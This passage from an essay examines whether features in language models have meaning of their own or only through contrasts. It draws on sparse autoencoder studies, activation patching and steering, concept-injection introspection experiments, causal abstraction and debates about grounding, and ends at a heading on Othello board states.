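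Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the 49,152 directions of an existing dictionary to see whether its features could be broken down further. The second autoencoder described each direction with an average of about four of its 2,304 features. The direction for Albert Einstein broke down into features for science, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words that start with a capital E. A language model given only the descriptions of the parts chose the right feature from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% by guessing.

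This is good evidence that some features combine others. But the second autoencoder captured only 55% of the variance in the directions. Most of the list for Einstein also fits many other German scientists, so some of what distinguishes him may be in the remaining 45%.

The features also vary between training runs. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random starting weights. They paired the features of two dictionaries and counted a pair as shared if both the encoder weights and the directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. For a part of Llama 3 8B, 30% of 131,000 features were shared. Many of the unshared features had clear interpretations, so they were not just noise. Autoencoders trained with the older kind of sparsity penalty shared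 more features than those that used TopK.

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg argue in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) that such differences are compatible with a single correct list, or dictionary, of features. They assume that every activation vector is a sum of a few atomic features from a very large set. They prove that if these features occur in a wide enough range of combinations, the correct dictionary is the only efficient one. A smaller dictionary that also rebuilt every vector exactly would sometimes need at least twice as many features as the correct one for a single text.

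They also prove that a dictionary too small for the whole list will tend to recover the most common atomic features. For example, a person who sees a tree beside a pavement from their window every day might invent one word for the pair, but to describe a tree in a field, they would need another word meaning "without the pavement". Separate words for tree and pavement are more useful in the long run, so a larger vocabulary should keep them.

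Peng and colleagues tested this on two text embedding models. They trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features on 90 million texts. About 70% of the directions in the 4,096-feature dictionaries had close matches in every larger dictionary. Dictionaries trained on different texts also shared many directions, as the table shows.

| Study | Difference between the dictionaries | Share of features that matched |
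|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose, Llama 3 8B | Random starting weights | 30% |
| Paulo and Belrose, Pythia 160M | Random starting weights | 42% |
| Peng and colleagues | Size, from 4,096 features to each larger size | About 70% |
| Peng and colleagues | Training texts | 26% to 59% |

These figures are not directly comparable, because the models differed and Peng and colleagues compared only directions, not encoder weights. But both studies found that common features were more likely to recur than rare ones. Paulo and Belrose also found less agreement between larger dictionaries, which contain more rare features. These results are consistent with the view that common features are fairly stable, while how rarer ones are divided depends heavily on the training run.

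Similar training data does not fully explain the agreement. Principal component analysis, an older method that finds the directions in which data vary most, usually gave almost no matches between different sets of texts, and never more than 15%.

Peng and colleagues also predicted that general features lost through splitting would return in large enough dictionaries. A feature for words starting with "a" did this, becoming less accurate as the dictionary grew and then more accurate again. The dip disappeared when they allowed the smaller dictionaries as many active features as the largest ones. This suggests that some splitting comes from setting the sparsity too high. The evidence is from embedding models, so we don't yet know whether features in chat models behave the same way.

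### Grindrod's defence of holism

Grindrod uses these faults to defend the view that a word's meaning lies in its nearness to other words. His argument can be put in five steps:

1. Autoencoder features suggest a rival view, in which a word's meaning is composed of features.
2. The fact that features can rebuild a word's vector does not make them parts of its meaning.
3. The features that autoencoders actually find are too specific to be the basic parts of word meanings.
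4. Features are arranged by similarity of meaning, as words are, so they can join words in a single network if they are countable.
5. Holism therefore survives the discovery of features.

In the rival view, context adds and removes features. In a sentence about a toy lion, for example, the model would remove the feature "ferocious" from "lion" and add "cuddly". Grindrod accepts that such a view could still be holist if every word were related to every basic meaning. Words that share many features will also tend to be close together, so both sides can accept that words have features and that similar words are near each other, while disagreeing about which fact explains the other.

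Grindrod imagines printing every English word on its own sheet of paper and cutting each sheet into ten vertical strips. Many strips would be identical, so anyone could rebuild thousands of words from a much smaller set of strips, but the strips would not be parts of the words' meanings. This example is a good reply to the claim that reconstruction alone proves composition. It is less effective against features like the one for the Golden Gate Bridge, which, unlike any strip of paper, responds to the bridge in several writing systems and in pictures. Grindrod grants that the interpretability of features counts in favour of the rival view.

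Grindrod also considers Jerry Fodor's older objection, known as the residuum problem. Everything red is coloured, so the meaning of "red" might seem to consist of colour plus something else. But what remains without colour does not seem to be a possible meaning, and if it can pick out red by itself, the colour part is redundant. Grindrod adds that features come in degrees, and asks what it would mean to halve the royal feature in "king". He doesn't commit to an answer.

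Different dictionaries can split the same vector in different ways, which gives a partial answer. Suppose the vector for a text about something red is (1, 1). One dictionary might rebuild it as colour, (1, 0), plus red, (0, 1). Another might keep the same direction for colour but use (−1, 1) for red, and rebuild the vector as 2 × (1, 0) + (−1, 1). Peng and colleagues point out that when one feature always accompanies another, such dictionaries are equally sparse and their features are active on the same texts. The red feature's direction, and so the remainder, still differs between them. It may therefore be a mistake to look for a separate meaning in the remainder.

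Absorption relies on the same redundancy that Fodor noticed. "Short" always starts with S, so the autoencoder can use less activation by leaving the S feature off. But the S component in the vector for "short" still affected the model's answers about spelling. Information that is redundant in a definition can still be useful to the model, which may process the first letters of all words in the same way. Half-strength features aren't obviously impossible, because the strength might reflect how confident the model is or how central a concept is to the text.

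Grindrod argues that features are too specific, based partly on the word "growing" in a sentence from *Moby-Dick*. Four features in Bricken and colleagues' small model were noticeably active for that word. They responded to forms of "grow", to words ending in "-ing", to words that predict "me" or "myself", and to verbs about the body. The first already contains most of the word's meaning. In a random sample from Gemma-2-2B, he found features for sports injuries, pilot credentials and video compression. A sample from a Matryoshka dictionary looked somewhat more general but still not like a list of basic meanings.

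These samples are too small to show much about the model. Peng and colleagues found that larger dictionaries keep about as many broad features as smaller ones while adding a long tail of specific ones. If a dictionary had 1,000 broad features and 15,000 specific ones, a random sample of 25 would contain only one or two broad features on average. Even if no feature were a basic part of word meaning, features could still have content of their own. For example, a feature that responds to pilot credentials might represent that specific subject without relying on any contrast with other features.

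Features are required to be countable because a feature is a direction, and there is always a third direction between any two. Grindrod worries that a network with one node for every direction would therefore have infinitely many nodes. He replies that we shouldn't expect a meaningful feature halfway between salt and air conditioning, so only some directions should count. This is plausible, but holism may not need a discrete list of features, because distances are well defined in a continuous space, just as they are between any two points on the Earth's surface. If it does need one, the best evidence for such a list comes from the theory of atomic features, which most opponents of holism would happily accept.

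Grindrod's argument shows that holism is compatible with features, but not that it explains them better, since two features could be near each other because of what each one represents.

### Atomism as an alternative

Grindrod acknowledges that the way researchers construct features suggests atomism, since an autoencoder produces a flat list in which no entry is defined by any other. Atomism would fit the Golden Gate feature, which people can detect and clamp without looking at the rest of the list. But the list is flat because researchers designed the autoencoder that way, so it doesn't show whether the model's features depend on one another.

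The features in Peng and colleagues' theory are atomic only in the sense that an efficient dictionary can't replace them with other features. This doesn't establish atomism, because a feature could be indivisible and still get its content from its relations to other features. Similarly, a chess bishop is not made of smaller pieces, but it is a bishop only because of the rules of the game.

Most of the evidence that features depend on one another is about dictionaries. Paulo and Belrose changed only the dictionary's random starting weights and left the model the same, so the resulting differences between features can't have been differences in the model. Training the dictionary with a different objective removed the gap for "Lily", and the vector for "short" always contained the S information. These cases don't support the claim that a model's own representations are defined by exclusion.

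Atomism would still have some difficulty if no dictionary were better than the others. An atomist needs to say which representations have contents of their own, and "blue", "square" and "blue square" can't all be basic. Leask and colleagues' results make this harder, while Peng and colleagues' results suggest it may be possible for the more common features. A dictionary is also trained to rebuild activations, not to match the model's computational steps. Whether the model uses blue and square separately depends on what later layers do with each direction.

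## Causal intervention: what changing a representation shows

Researchers change a direction while the model is running to find out what later layers do with it. The argument against the differential claim relies on these experiments to support its premise that changing a single feature has a stable effect on the model. But each experiment measures a change from some baseline, and whether a component seems to matter at all can depend on which baseline is chosen.

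### Replacing, removing and adding

Activation patching replaces an activation in one run of the model with an activation from another run. Munigety applied it to GPT-2 small with sentences like "When Mary and Tom went to the shop, Tom gave a book to", where the next word should be "Mary". The measure was the score of the right name minus the score of the other one. The researcher first runs the model on this sentence and saves its activations, then runs it on a sentence with two different names. A third run repeats the second with one saved activation put in, to see how much of the preference for "Mary" returns:

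recovery = (patched run − second run) / (first run − second run).

If the preference is 4 in the first run, 0 in the second and 3 after patching, the recovery is 0.75. Patching the output of one attention head in layer 9 gave a recovery of 1.02, slightly more than the whole gap between the two runs. Patching a head in layer 10 gave −0.54, which means the preference moved further from its value in the first run. The choice of sentences determines what this method can find. Because the two sentences differed only in their names, it could find components that carry names, but not ones that carry the place or the object.

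Patching can also replace only part of a vector. In Muratore and Mathis (2026), *Programmable Semantic Interventions*, the formula is

h_new = πh_s + (I − π)h_b,

where h_b is the activation for the prompt under study and h_s is the activation for the other prompt. The matrix π keeps the part of a vector that lies along the chosen directions, and I − π keeps the rest. If the chosen direction is the first axis, h_b is (2, 5) and h_s is (7, 1), the new activation is (7, 5).

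Ablation removes a component by replacing its output with a fixed value, usually zero or the component's average over many texts. The table shows three invented components that each add their output to the score of the right answer.

| Component | Output in this text | Average output | Change in score if set to zero | Change in score if set to average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 5 | −5 | 0 |
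| B | 0 | −3 | 0 | −3 |
| C | 5 | 1 | −5 | −4 |

Component A looks essential when a researcher sets it to zero, but useless when it is set to its average across texts. Both verdicts are correct, because A raises the score by about the same amount in every text and so carries no information about this one. Component B usually lowers the score but doesn't in this text, so it looks useless when set to zero and important when set to its average.

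Setting a component to zero can also put the model in a state that no text would produce. Patching partly avoids this. As Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) explain in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, patching only uses values the component takes for some actual input, although the combination of old and new values may still be unnatural.

The third method, steering, adds a vector v to an activation h:

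h′ = h + αv.

The number α sets the strength of the addition, and the baseline is the same prompt without it. Clamping a feature, as in the Golden Gate Bridge experiment, is similar, but it fixes the feature's total amount rather than the amount added.

### The capital of the state containing Dallas

In a well-known case, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) combined several of these methods to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight Anthropic model from 2024. Given the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model answered "Austin". It might have memorised this answer or computed it in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin.

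The researchers trained a relative of the sparse autoencoder, with 30 million features, to imitate the model's feed-forward layers. They traced how the features active on this prompt affected one another and grouped those with related meanings by hand, under labels such as Dallas, Texas, "capital", "say a capital" and "say Austin". The trace contained both the two-step route through Texas and a shortcut.

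The trace described an imitation of the model, so the researchers then tested it on the model itself. They inhibited one group of features at a time by setting each feature to a negative multiple of its normal activation. Inhibiting the Dallas group weakened the Texas features but left "say a capital" almost unchanged, and the model named other state capitals. Inhibiting the "capital" group weakened "say a capital" but left the Texas features almost unchanged. Setting the Dallas features below zero pushed the model away from Dallas, beyond just removing information about it. Setting them to zero might have had smaller effects.

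For the final test, they needed features for another state, so they ran the prompt again with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and found a group for California in the position where the Texas group had been. They returned to the Dallas prompt, inhibited the Texas group and activated the California group, and the model answered "Sacramento".

This result would be hard to explain if the model had only memorised that "Dallas" and "capital" go with "Austin". It also supports the premise about single features, because the state features could change separately from the capital-city features. The California features came from a prompt about Oakland and had the right effect in a prompt about Dallas.

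Someone who thinks representations are defined only by differences can describe the same experiment as a move from one position to another in a system of states. The researchers suppressed the Texas features while adding the California ones, so the result doesn't show what the California features would have done with the Texas features still active. When the researchers swapped in features for places that were not US states, they sometimes needed a stronger injection to change the answer. They suggest that these features fit less naturally into this part of the model. The later steps may be suited to choosing among states, which would make the alternatives to Texas part of how the mechanism works. But the result would also fit if each place had its own features and the model had learned the step from state to capital mainly from examples of states.

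Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that their method gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the published cases are successes that show only a small part of what the model does. Some agreement between trace and intervention is guaranteed, because the researchers hold earlier features at values they have set. For this reason, they put most weight on changes in the model's actual output, such as the change to "Sacramento".

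### Effects that recur across prompts

If an intervention succeeds in a single prompt, its effect could depend on that prompt. If the same change to a representation has a matching effect in many prompts that share little else, the best explanation is usually that the representation contributes something of its own. For example, the update that turned "Poland" into "Warsaw" in GPT-2 Medium could also turn "China" into "Beijing".

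The same researchers at Anthropic also had Claude 3.5 Haiku continue a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". At the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, features for the possible rhymes "rabbit" and "habit" were already active. Weakening these features and strengthening a feature for "green", found in a different poem, changed the probability of the last word, but only when the researchers did it at the line break. The "green" feature could therefore affect a poem other than the one where it was found, but its effect depended on its position in the text.

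*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a later Anthropic paper, introduces the Jacobian lens, which measures how a small change in an activation affects the scores of present and future tokens. The lens defines a concept's vector by averaging this effect over a thousand prompts, to separate a general readiness to mention France, for example, from the use of France in one prompt. If J is the matrix of average effects at some layer and u is the unembedding vector for "France", the vector for France at that layer is uJ.

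Averaging removes the dependence on a particular prompt but not the dependence on other tokens. As the tests of the first premise showed, adding one vector c to every unembedding vector leaves all predictions unchanged. It would also shift every token's vector by the same amount, from uJ to uJ + cJ. The model's predictions therefore determine the difference between the vectors for France and Spain, but not either vector alone.

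The paper also describes a way to swap two concepts. Suppose part of an activation is 5 times the France vector plus 1 times the Spain vector. Exchanging the two amounts gives 1 times the France vector plus 5 times the Spain vector, so the activation moves by 4 times the Spain vector minus the France vector, taken as a single difference. Every such swap moves the activation along a difference vector, which fits the view that representations are defined only by differences.

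The fact that every change can be written as a difference doesn't show that there are only differences, nor does it make this redescription the better account. The instruction "Walk two streets north" describes only a displacement and has the same effect from many starting points. We can also calculate a displacement for each person told "Go to the station", although that instruction leads to the same place from every starting point. Recurrence shows that the contribution is stable, which both sides can accept.

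### Injecting a concept

In some steering experiments, researchers ask the model what has changed. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026, first appeared in 2025), Lindsey told Claude models that a researcher might inject "thoughts" into their activations, then asked whether they detected one and what it was about.

For the main test, Lindsey chose 50 words at random and built a vector for each. For bread, the procedure took the activation just before the model's reply to "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average activation for the same request about other words:

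v = a(bread) − average of a(other words).

The experimenter then added v to the activations while the model processed the question about injected thoughts and generated its reply. At the best layer, about two thirds of the way through the model, Claude Opus 4.1 both reported the injection and named the right concept in about 20% of trials. None of the standard models reported an injected thought in 100 trials without an injection.

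Several controls tested simpler explanations. The vectors did not increase yes answers to unrelated questions whose normal answer was no, which suggests they did not just make the model more likely to say yes to anything. To test whether the model said yes to get a chance to talk about bread, another prompt invited it to talk about a concept of its choice if it detected nothing. It still detected the injection in 18% of 50 trials. Random vectors had to be much longer to have any effect, and even then they succeeded in only 9 of 100 trials.

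The same vectors also affected the model's answers in other tasks. In one, the model could name the injected concept while correctly copying an unrelated sentence. In another, the experimenter put an out-of-place word such as "bread" into the model's reply and asked whether it had meant to say that. The model normally called the word an accident, but it was more likely to say it was intentional if the experimenter had also injected the "bread" vector before the word.

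Each vector comes from a subtraction, but subtracting one thing from another doesn't always leave a contrast between them. If a cook weighs a full jar of honey and subtracts the weight of an empty jar, the result is the weight of the honey, not a relation between honey and glass. So the construction doesn't establish the differential claim, though it seems to favour it.

Whether the bread vector is like this depends on what the researcher subtracts. Suppose the wording of the request contributes (5, 5) to every activation, and bread adds (1, 2), of which (0, 2) stands for food. If the other words' contributions average to zero, subtraction removes only the wording's contribution and leaves (1, 2). If the other words are all foods, their average is (5, 7) and subtraction leaves (1, 0), only what distinguishes bread from other foods. With randomly chosen words, the result should be closer to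 the first case, though anything that most words share will still disappear.

The one-word answer is weaker evidence for positive content than it may seem, because the model was asked what the thought was about and had to choose a word whatever the vector represented. Lindsey also injected the vectors with their signs reversed. At a suitable strength, the model detected these about as well as the originals, but the words it named, such as "mirror" and "Pennsylvania", had no discernible pattern. If the bread vector represented a contrast, one might expect its reverse to represent the opposite contrast. But one side of that contrast is an average of many words, which has no obvious meaning, so the result is weak evidence either way.

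### Noticing an injection and naming it

Later work suggests that detecting an injected concept and naming it are separate abilities. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the experiment on two large open models with 821 concepts. Depending on the layer, Qwen3-235B detected up to 53.9% of injections but named the right concept at most 13.9% of the time. When it named a specific wrong concept, it guessed "apple" in 74.8% of cases, whatever the researchers had injected. "Apple" was also the most common wrong guess of Llama 3.1 405B, at 21.3%.

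They conclude that the models detect that something is unusual but not what it is, and that they name the concept correctly because steering makes them talk about it anyway. They also found a stronger bias towards answering yes than the original study had. At one layer and steering strength, Qwen said in 29% of coherent replies that it felt as though it had hands, though it said yes more often when asked about injected thoughts.

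*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reached a similar conclusion by tracing the two abilities inside Gemma 3 27B, where they relied on largely different parts of the network. The study also tested whether models detect changes only in certain directions, by injecting both A − B and B − A for pairs of concepts A and B. If detection depended on a single direction, at most one of the two could trigger it. Both triggered it in 23.3% of pairs for concepts that the model usually detected, compared with 3.2% for concepts that it usually missed. This suggests that the model responds to a departure from what the context would lead to, rather than to a particular content.

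Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, doubt that the models detect interventions at all. In the original design, "my activations were changed" and "my current state is unusual" were true in exactly the same trials. A truth probe trained only on statements without negations has the same kind of problem. Singh et al. added a third condition, in which the prompt alone pushed the model towards a concept. Four open models often wrongly reported an injection in this condition, even when the instructions explained the difference.

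*A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could locate a change to their representations, without asking them to identify its content. The researchers injected a vector at one of ten labelled positions in a fixed text. Three models chose the right position in 44% to 66% of trials on average, compared with 10% by guessing, though the researchers had first selected the 300 concepts that worked best.

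Patching the outputs of 32 attention heads from a run with an injection into a run without one made the model more likely to report a position. Patching such a set of heads in the other direction made it more likely to report nothing. One or two heads in a later layer mainly affected which position it named. When the two groups received outputs from injections at different positions, the model usually named the position of the injection patched into the later heads.

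Random vectors of the same length did worse than chance in this task. But *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) points out that such controls match the size of a change but not how much it disrupts the model's processing. A concept vector may be easier to notice because it causes more disruption, regardless of what it represents.

These criticisms weaken the case for introspection more than the case for positive content. If a model says "bread" only because the vector steers it towards bread, it has not examined its own state, but the vector still has an effect specific to bread in a conversation about something else. The argument against the differential claim depends on stable effects of this kind. Whether a model notices an injection is little evidence of what the vector represents, since models often notice one and then wrongly guess "apple".

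### Selective features with weak effects

A feature can also respond very selectively to one thing but have little effect on the output. Munigety trained a small sparse autoencoder on the sentences about giving and found features for individual names. The feature for "Sid" was 321 times as active when Sid was the right answer as when Sid was the other person. Removing it lowered the model's preference for the right name by only 0.34, from a normal value of nearly 4. The feature for "Jane" was only 19 times as active when Jane was the right answer, but removing it lowered the preference by 1.16.

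Across the ten most selective features, the correlation between this ratio and the effect of removal was −0.56. With only ten features, a correlation this strong would arise by chance about 9% of the time, so it is weak evidence that more selective features tend to matter less. The ratio is also unreliable because it becomes very large whenever the activation for the other role is close to zero. It is safer to conclude that selectivity is a poor guide to causal importance.

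The model still gave the right answer on 98% of prompts after fifteen of these features were removed together. The ten most selective features were for ten different names, so removing many at once may take away only one or two that matter for any particular sentence. Even so, the result means that the model has other ways to reach the answer.

The result most relevant to the dispute came from rewording the sentences, for example to "After Mary and Tom arrived at the shop, it was Tom who handed a book to". The features remained strongly active, but the average effect of removing them fell from 0.89 to 0.42. Recovery for the attention head in layer 9 changed much less, from 1.02 to 0.96. A feature can therefore keep tracking the same name while its effect on the output changes. The autoencoder was trained on only 2,000 sentences of one type, so features from a larger dictionary might do better.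 But an opponent of the differential claim can't assume that a feature has a stable effect just because it responds to a stable set of texts.

### Matching any algorithm to any network

Interventions can also seem to succeed because of the method that selects what to change. Many experiments use causal abstraction, in which researchers match parts of a network to the steps of a simple algorithm and check whether changing a part has the same effect as changing the matching step. An alignment map translates an activation vector into a list of new variables. The researchers replace one variable with its value from another input, turn the list back into an activation with the inverse map, and run the rest of the network from there. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such changes after which the network and the algorithm give the same answer.

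Most studies allow only linear maps, which treat each variable as a set of directions. In Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, the map could be any invertible function. They proved that one can then match any algorithm for a task to any network, under five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as all finite texts can.
2. No two inputs produce the same activations at any layer.
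3. At every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
4. The network has enough parts, in the right order, to match the steps of the algorithm.
5. The network solves the task.

The result depends mostly on the second and third assumptions. Because every input has its own activation, a complex enough map can assign each activation whatever value the algorithm would have at that step. After a swap, the map only has to supply some activation that leads to the required answer, and the third assumption ensures that one exists. The map then contains the algorithm, so the network need not contain anything like it.

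Experiments with language models gave the same result even without the fifth assumption. The task was again to name the person who receives something, and the algorithm first worked out the order of the names. Nonlinear maps matched the algorithm perfectly to untrained models, whose weights were still random. They also matched it to two small trained models that had never learned the task. The accuracy of linear maps followed the model's progress in training more closely, but it was sometimes higher than the model's own accuracy, so even linear maps may add something the network lacks.

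The nonlinear maps failed when the test sentences contained names that were absent from the training sentences. The theorem guarantees only that a perfect map exists for a given set of inputs, not that it will work on new ones. Testing a map on new inputs is therefore a useful way to separate real structure from a codebook. Geiger and colleagues also think that generalisation and prediction should help decide which maps to allow.

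Newman's objection applies here too. If any invertible function counts as a way of reading a network, then even a random network counts as running any algorithm. Saying that a network runs a particular algorithm is therefore informative only if we restrict which functions count. For language models, the usual restriction is to assume that features are directions, so an intervention that relies on this assumption can't also prove it.

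This problem affects the Dallas experiment less. The researchers named their groups of features before they measured any effects, and they did not train the features to make the model output "Sacramento". Their method still assumes that features are directions, but it doesn't allow the freedom that the theorem requires.

### Contrastive causes and contrastive content

Every intervention compares what happened with what would have happened otherwise. For Geiger and colleagues, explaining an outcome means finding what made a difference to it, which depends on the alternative. For example, taking the 8:05 train explains why Ana arrived on time if she would otherwise have taken the 8:35, but not if she would otherwise have taken the 7:45. Similarly, the Texas features caused the model to output "Austin" rather than "Sacramento" if the alternative was the California features. If the alternative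 was no state at all, they may only have caused it to output "Austin" rather than some other capital.

Even if every causal claim compares what happened with an alternative, so that interventions only give evidence about contrasts, it doesn't follow that representations are defined only by their differences. Evidence about contrasts can still be evidence about something with properties of its own. For example, how much difference Ana's choice of train made depends on which other trains she could have taken, but her train leaves at 8:05 regardless of the alternatives.

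In Muratore and Mathis's method, the researcher lists the possible answers before the experiment. In one example, the answer to a multiple-choice question is one of the labels X, C, P and A. The model gives C a probability of 0.70 and each of the others 0.05. These add up to 0.85, so C's share of the total is 0.82. As with probes, changing the contrast class changes the measurement but not the representation. If the researcher left P off the list, C's share would rise to 0.875, but the activation and the model's probability for C would stay the same.

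A holist can answer that the relevant contrasts are the ones the model has learned, not the ones the researcher chose. The word *mutton* limits the value of *sheep* even in conversations where nobody uses it. Similarly, even inactive features for Ohio and Nevada might help determine what the California features represent. Interventions on a trained model rarely test this, because they change a few activations and leave what the model has learned in place.

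A direct test of the differential claim would have to change the alternatives a model learns. Researchers could train two models on texts that differ only in whether they mention certain other states, then compare what activates the California features in each model and what those features do. If the features responded to different texts or led to different answers, that would support the differential claim. Swapping Texas for California in a single model does not provide this support, because the alternatives stay the same.

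## Whether the content is about the world

When researchers swapped the Texas features in a model for California features, its answer changed from "Austin" to "Sacramento". This shows what the features do inside the model, but not whether they are about Texas itself or only about the word "Texas" and the words that occur with it. The reference reading of the differential claim allows only the second, because it says content never extends beyond relations inside the system. The opposing argument depends on the premise that features track something in the world, which looked weak for a model trained only on text.

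### The vector grounding problem

In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked how the symbols in a computer program could mean anything except to the people who read them. He imagined someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Every entry leads to more Chinese words, so the learner never reaches anything the words stand for. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) likewise asks whether the vectors in a language model have intrinsic meaning, which would not depend on anyone interpreting them. These vectors are less arbitrary than symbols, since training puts words with similar uses near each other, but that relates them only to other vectors.

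Part of the difficulty is that researchers use "grounding" for at least five different connections.

| Kind of grounding | What it connects | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Referential | A representation and a thing in the world | "Paris" and the city |
| Sensorimotor | A word and representations of perception or movement | "Football" and the sight of a pitch |
| Relational | A word and other words | "Bachelor" and "unmarried" |
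| Communicative | Two speakers' interpretations | Asking someone to rephrase an unclear remark |
| Epistemic | An expression and a store of information | A diagnostic program consulting its medical rules |

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that only referential grounding solves the problem. Linking "football" to a stored image of a pitch leaves unexplained what makes the image an image of a pitch. The same goes for links to other words, to another speaker's representations or to a database. Coelho Mollo and Millière allow a partial exception for logical words such as "and", whose meaning may consist entirely in their relations to other expressions, but such words do not stand for things in the world.

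*Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) does not claim that a model with grounded vectors understands language, and therefore discusses what referential grounding achieves if it isn't evidence of understanding. Grounding would matter to the dispute about differences because a single vector that was about salt would refute the reference reading, whether or not the model understood anything about salt.

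### Causes and training history

Coelho Mollo and Millière take two conditions from theories of content that philosophers developed for animals. The first is that a state must carry information about its cause, as smoke carries information about fire and certain cells in the visual cortex carry information about the edges that activate them. Every effect meets this condition, so it alone would make representations far too common. The second is that the system must use the state because of the information it carries.

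The other condition is historical, and its purpose is to explain error. The same cells also fire at the edges of an illusory triangle. This counts as a mistake only if the cells are supposed to do something. Hearts are supposed to pump blood because past hearts helped animals survive by pumping it. Similarly, a cell has the function of detecting edges if evolution or learning preserved it because it carried information about edges.

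A model trained on text can meet the causal condition indirectly, because people write about things they have seen and handled, and their texts carry traces of those things. People often rely on such causal chains too. Hardly anyone has handled enriched uranium, but most people can think about it because of what others have said. In a later post on the Brains Blog, Coelho Mollo and Millière acknowledge the important difference that a language model depends on such chains completely.

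The historical condition is harder to meet, because a model's immediate task is to predict the next token, and success at that depends only on the text. The strongest case that models meet it comes from preference tuning, a later stage of training in which people compare pairs of answers. Suppose they compare the answer that salt lowers the freezing point of water with the answer that salt raises it. If they prefer the true answer, training strengthens the internal states that helped produce it. Those states succeeded because of how water behaves, so they acquire the function of carrying information about it. They have this function even if the model sometimes makes mistakes, just as a heart has the function of pumping blood even if it sometimes fails.

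Coelho Mollo and Millière argue more cautiously that predicting text may sometimes be enough to give a model's representations content about the world. Each situation can be described in many ways, so a model can predict descriptions more efficiently by representing the situation than by memorising sentences. They expect this mainly in narrow domains with strict rules, such as board games.

Their view also implies that pictures and robot bodies are neither necessary nor sufficient for reference. CLIP, an older model, is a doubtful case because its training rewarded only matching pictures with captions. By this standard, the Golden Gate Bridge feature's response to pictures does not prove that it refers to the bridge. Newer robot models such as Google's Gemini Robotics, whose training combines images, language and movements, differ because training preserves some of their internal states for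 helping the robot act successfully.

If an untrained model's random weights happened to be identical to those of a trained model, it would give the same answers. Coelho Mollo and Millière say that its states would nevertheless refer to nothing, because they have no history. This conflicts with the assumption that content must affect what a model does, which made the argument for the differential claim much stronger. The two models would have the same vectors, the same relations among them and the same response to every intervention, yet only one would have content. Anyone who finds this hard to accept has a reason to look for content in the finished model rather than in its history.

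### Objections to grounding through training

In an earlier article, Grindrod objected that fine-tuning is too marginal a procedure to account for meaning in language models, since it is not what makes them so impressive. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that impressive output and meaning are separate matters, since many simple animals have states with meaning and a complex system might produce impressive output without any. This is a good reply, but preference tuning gives functions only to states that helped to produce the preferred answers, so it may give one to the feature for salt but not to thousands of other features.

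Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?*, argues that theories that base content on selection work for animals because an animal's success depends directly on the world. A frog that strikes at shadows instead of flies goes hungry. A language model succeeds when a human rater approves of its answer, so in Cojocariu's view it is connected to the world only through the rater.

This objection is serious when raters judge answers by how plausible they sound. If they prefer a fluent falsehood, training strengthens whatever produced it. The objection is weaker if the raters check the facts, and weaker still if the reward depends on whether a program runs or a robot picks up the right object. Cojocariu also holds that grounding consists in an organism's experience, as when a cat tracks a mouse or a child gets to know cats before learning the word. On that view, no model trained on text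 could be grounded, whatever its training rewarded, but Coelho Mollo and Millière do not share the theory of experience that this conclusion rests on.

Their account may also count too many systems as referring to the world. In a comment on the blog post, Wojciech Kryszak pointed out that engineers tune the internal states of an ordinary industrial controller because those states guide successful behaviour. If such a controller keeps a tank at 60 degrees, Coelho Mollo and Millière could accept that one of its states represents the temperature, since they do not think representation requires a mind. But reference would then be a fairly modest achievement.

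### Colours and maps

Several experiments have compared relations inside models with relations outside them. The best known predate 2025 and used models that developers have since replaced. In *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?* (2021), Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues compared the vectors for colour terms in BERT and similar models with a colour space in which distances roughly match how different two colours look to people. The two arrangements were significantly alike, and matched better for warm colours than for cool ones.

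Patel and Pavlick (2022), in *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces*, tested whether a model could connect the relations among colour names to actual colours. They gave GPT-3 and smaller models a few dozen examples pairing colour names with RGB codes, which specify amounts of red, green and blue, and then tested them on other colours. In one control they rotated the colour space, so that the names had new codes but kept their relations to one another. In another they assigned the codes at random. The largest model did much better with the rotated codes than with the random ones, so it was using the relations and not just recalling the usual codes.

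The rotated version also shows that the distances between color codes do not determine which point is red. Suppose we move each number in an RGB code one place to the right and put the last number first. Red, (255, 0, 0), becomes green, (0, 255, 0), and yellow, (255, 255, 0), becomes cyan, (0, 255, 255). Red and yellow are 255 apart, and so are green and cyan. All the other distances stay the same too. In the experiment, the examples in the prompt indicated which point was red.

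Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, ran the names of almost 40,000 places through Llama-2 models and trained linear probes to predict each place's latitude and longitude from the activations. For places that were not in the probe's training data, the probe's predictions from the largest model's activations accounted for about 91% of the variation in the coordinates.

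As a stricter test, the researchers left whole regions, such as a country, out of the probe's training data. The probe then tended to put the missing region in the right direction relative to other places but in the wrong position on the map. They concluded that the model had probably learned the geography, while the probe had partly memorised how to convert the model's coordinates into human ones. On this reading, the model contained the relative positions, but the researchers supplied the connection to latitude and longitude.

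In *Beyond Pattern Matching*, Kelly argues that such probes work across different datasets, which confirms that they detect the property itself and not something that merely accompanies it. The truth probes that failed on negated statements are a reason for more caution. Texts can also reveal geography without a neural network. In *Language Encodes Geographical Information*, Louwerse and Zwaan (2009) estimated the locations of the 50 largest US cities from patterns of word use.

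### Board states in Othello

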